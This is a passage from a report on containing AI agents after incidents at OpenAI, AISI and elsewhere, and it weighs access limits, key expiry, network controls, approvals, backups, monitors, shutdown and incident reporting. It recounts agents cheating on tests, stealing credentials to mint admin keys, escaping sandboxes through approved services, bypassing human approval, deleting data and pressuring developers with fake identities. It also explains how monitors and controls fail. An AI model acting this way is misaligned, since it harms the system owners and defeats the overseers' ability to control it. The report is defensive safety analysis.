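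Experiments confirm that taking away access works. Bouke notes that cheating fell to nearly zero when researchers hid the tests in ImpossibleBench from the agents. But hiding the tests also prevents agents from using them to check their work. Tight controls also slow agents down. More runs ran out of time on solvable tasks under the company-style restrictions that Davidovich and colleagues tested.

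Short-lived keys limit the damage from a leak. A key that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it a week later. The 14 Hugging Face keys that an agent found in a public dataset still worked, and OpenAI's timeline records that Artifactory issued agents keys valid for a year. A more skilled agent can get around expiry dates if it gains the means to make its own keys. Agents stole the means to do this from Artifactory on 13 July, and six days later other agents used it to create a new administrator key.

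Restricted network access lets an agent contact only approved services, but a flaw in one of those services can give the agent a way out. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got out through Artifactory, which it was allowed to use. OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory three days earlier. The new copy rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, then failed within two days.

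OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume a single control is fully reliable, and it recommends using several that work independently. If two barriers each let through 5% of attempts, 0.25% get past both when the barriers fail independently, but 5% do when the same flaw defeats both. An approved service that can pass through every barrier creates such a flaw.

Network limits can also make a test less realistic. AISI already used finely tuned network controls in its other evaluations, but it had left the internet open in its cyber ranges because a human attacker would have internet access. Evaluators face a similar choice when they pick web addresses for fictional companies. Using addresses reserved for testing, which nobody can register, could prevent the kind of mix-up that led Irregular's test agents to attack real websites. But an agent might recognise such an address, realise it is in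 a test and behave differently.

A system can hold an irreversible command until a person approves it, but this protects only against agents whose permissions don't let them skip the approval. Railway's system deleted PocketOS's storage without anyone's approval. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but its Kiro agent bypassed the rule by using an engineer's elevated access.

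People also get tired of approving requests. If an agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes ten seconds to read, a person spends 33 minutes a day reading them. With four agents, she spends more than two hours, and since nearly every request is harmless, she will probably start approving them unread. If the agents asked only about deletions, payments and messages to strangers, that might cut the number to a handful.

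OpenAI's coding tool can have a second model review requests for elevated permissions and either block them or pass them to the user. The reviewing model did well on records from the Hugging Face attack, but the agents in those records had never faced this kind of review, so they had no chance to adapt to it.

Approval is also the barrier most vulnerable to a persuasive agent. In AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent used fake identities to press a project's developers to accept malicious code. It failed because people were vigilant, not because of a technical barrier.

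### Smaller losses

A backup protects data from an agent only if the agent's key can't delete the backup. At PocketOS, a single request removed both the live data and Railway's ordinary backups from view.

Keeping a backup under a separate account protects it until the agent finds that account's key. Some storage services block all deletions before a set date, even by an administrator, which is much harder for a skilled agent to get around. However, the owner then has to keep paying to store data saved by mistake, and may be unable to erase a customer's records promptly when privacy law requires it. Owners can test any backup by restoring it to a spare machine and timing the process.

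Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The system hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, which is now 48 hours for deletions like the one at PocketOS. The delay has to apply to deletions by programs as well as people, and the agent must not be able to use its key to shorten it. Delays and backups don't help once an agent has copied private data somewhere public.

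A spending cap limits the loss even when nobody is watching. The journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs would not have paid $31 for a dozen with a $5 limit on the card. Caps need to cover total spending, not just each payment. The simulated bank in Yu and colleagues' experiment limited single transfers to $1,000 and therefore needed a second rule against splitting larger sums.

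Limiting the number of agents helps most when they share what they find. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding a working key and passes on any it finds, cutting the group from 100 agents to ten lowers the group's chance of getting one from 63% to about 10%. But a smaller group takes longer to do the work. Operators can keep more of a large group's speed by closing the channels between agents that are supposed to work separately, as OpenAI did when it removed Artifactory from the environments where its research agents run.

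Researchers have published much less about how well backups, delays and caps contain agents than about how well prompts do. The effect of these safeguards on a simple deletion is predictable because it doesn't depend on what the model decides, but it is harder to predict in a long attack, when the agents may spend days looking for the keys to the backup.

### Shorter incidents

A monitor that can't stop a run depends on someone acting on its alerts. On 27 June, staff at OpenAI investigated an alert, found agents using Artifactory to get into other parts of the network, and let the run continue. When AISI's staff got an alert, they stopped every related run within an hour and cut off internal access to the most capable models. But that alert took up to three days to arrive, because AISI was monitoring its network in general and not the evaluation itself.

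OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system built to react sooner. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a response could take an hour.

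In the Hugging Face attack, a Hugging Face server first exposed its own files to an agent at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04 working keys from the server were on the agents' message board. A response within an hour would have been too late to stop the keys from spreading among the agents, but it would have come well before the agents first ran a command on a server that afternoon. It would have made no difference at PocketOS, because the deletion there took nine seconds.

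The shutdown mechanism also has to work. When an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted environment in September, the alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run went on for hours. OpenAI had said in August that it was developing tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end them automatically if staff don't respond. Such tools need regular testing.

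OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would have to investigate or pause ten harmless tasks every day, and might come to assume that an alert is nothing serious.

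More capable models may weaken this protection. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from AISI's tests of frontier models before their release, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning could therefore become less effective even if the company runs it as before.

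### What OpenAI and AISI have changed

Both organisations have restricted network access and expanded monitoring since July.

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Technical controls meant to keep high-risk work off the internet, with separate layers around the sandbox and the wider system | Staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default |
| Monitoring | Required for training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Watches evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions |
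| Preventing attempts | More training against unauthorised access and other harm to outsiders | Checks that agents can solve the task by the intended route |
| Work paused | Two weeks of training on its latest models; its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August | The highest-risk cyber evaluations |

When OpenAI announced its new security requirements in August, it had only begun to put some of them in place, and many research projects were still waiting to move to safer environments. It gave priority to safety and alignment work. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face attack. It had also found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might pose a critical cybersecurity risk.

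AISI announced on 1 October that it had made its three promised changes and could resume most evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as the first phase of the work.

No outside organisation appears to have published a test of either set of changes. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements, and its own safety committees reviewed the plans. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the scope agreed with the company. AISI had help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is also part of the government. AISI planned an independent review with METR, but no result seems to be public.

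The September escape is the closest thing to an unplanned test of OpenAI's changes. The escape was detected within the company's 30-minute target, but containment and automatic shutdown both failed.

There is also reason to doubt that better training has solved the problem at its source. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra had never overstepped in OpenAI's own test of hard and impossible tasks. OpenAI can't rely on that result in every setting, so it still needs limits that hold when the model tries to get past them.

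### Learning from incidents

After the TWA crash of 1974, US aviation made it easier for crews to admit mistakes. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report a near miss to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so crews have less reason to fear reporting to it. The regulator waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Many airlines also analyse routine flight recordings, which can reveal an unsafe approach that no pilot reported.

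The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates plane crashes. It can demand evidence and decides for itself what to examine. The airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone determines the probable cause. It can't fine anyone or order changes, but it publishes recommendations, and the public can see whether the regulator and the companies follow them.

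AI companies could copy much of this. A forbidden command that the system blocks is a near miss, and a company that logs every one has something like an airline's routine flight data. If blocked attempts doubled after a new model arrived, staff would have a warning before one got through. A neutral body could then run a confidential scheme to pass warnings between competing companies.

Gemini broke into three real companies during one of Irregular's tests in May, and Meta's agent attacked a real service during another in July. A quick warning after the May break-ins could have led Irregular's other customers to check whether their test networks were open to the internet. Such a warning was possible only if someone noticed the break-ins at the time, which is not publicly known.

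Britain is moving towards mandatory incident reporting. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced changes to a cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses and ensure that serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details were still open, including which organisations would have to report.

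Independent investigators still depend on the companies they investigate. OpenAI, for example, chose the single week that Wijk and colleagues could examine. METR wants companies to log every incident in which an agent acts against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder, those researchers would interview staff, study complete records and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

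METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have also agreed to host outside evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators would have about as much access as an employee. But the first will be the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose and will pay, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture's ties to Anthropic would make it harder to convince people that its reports are impartial.

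Public registries already exist, but many of their entries rely on press coverage. In the OECD's entry *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary attributes OpenAI's two-week pause to the attack but omits the concern about Astra's abilities, which OpenAI gave as a separate reason. Someone studying what makes companies pause would draw the wrong lesson from it. A registry would be more reliable if companies filed standard reports based on their own records.

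Bouke proposes a minimum for such reports. The table applies it to two of OpenAI's incidents, both of which happened in evaluations.

| What the report should state | Hugging Face | Australian statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent finish its task within its scope? | No, in Bouke's assessment | Unknown |
| Did it have a way to stop, and did it use it? | No way to stop reported; nearly all agents continued | Unknown |
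| What let the action succeed? | Open internet access, exposed keys, wide permissions | Open internet access, exposed or shared keys, wide permissions |
| How many agents took part, and how did they share information? | About 1,200 on a message board, about 700 in the attack | Unknown |
| When did it happen, when did the developer detect it, and when did it become public? | 11–13 July; 20 July; 21 July | 18 June; 11 August; 24 September |

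The gaps in the record of the Australian portal incident show how much a standard reporting form would add. Nobody can tell whether a better task would have prevented the incident without knowing whether the agent could have completed the one it had. The dates are also useful because they show that OpenAI took 54 days to notice, compared with about a week for Hugging Face.

Bouke's list is meant for estimating how likely agents are to escape, so it omits most of what determines the damage. A report should also state what the agent's permissions let it reach, what it changed or copied, how much the owners restored, how someone stopped the agent, and how many attempts were blocked. Companies would have to keep the agent's full logs, its instructions, and the permissions of every key it used, because investigators can't reconstruct these after a company deletes the logs or changes the keys.
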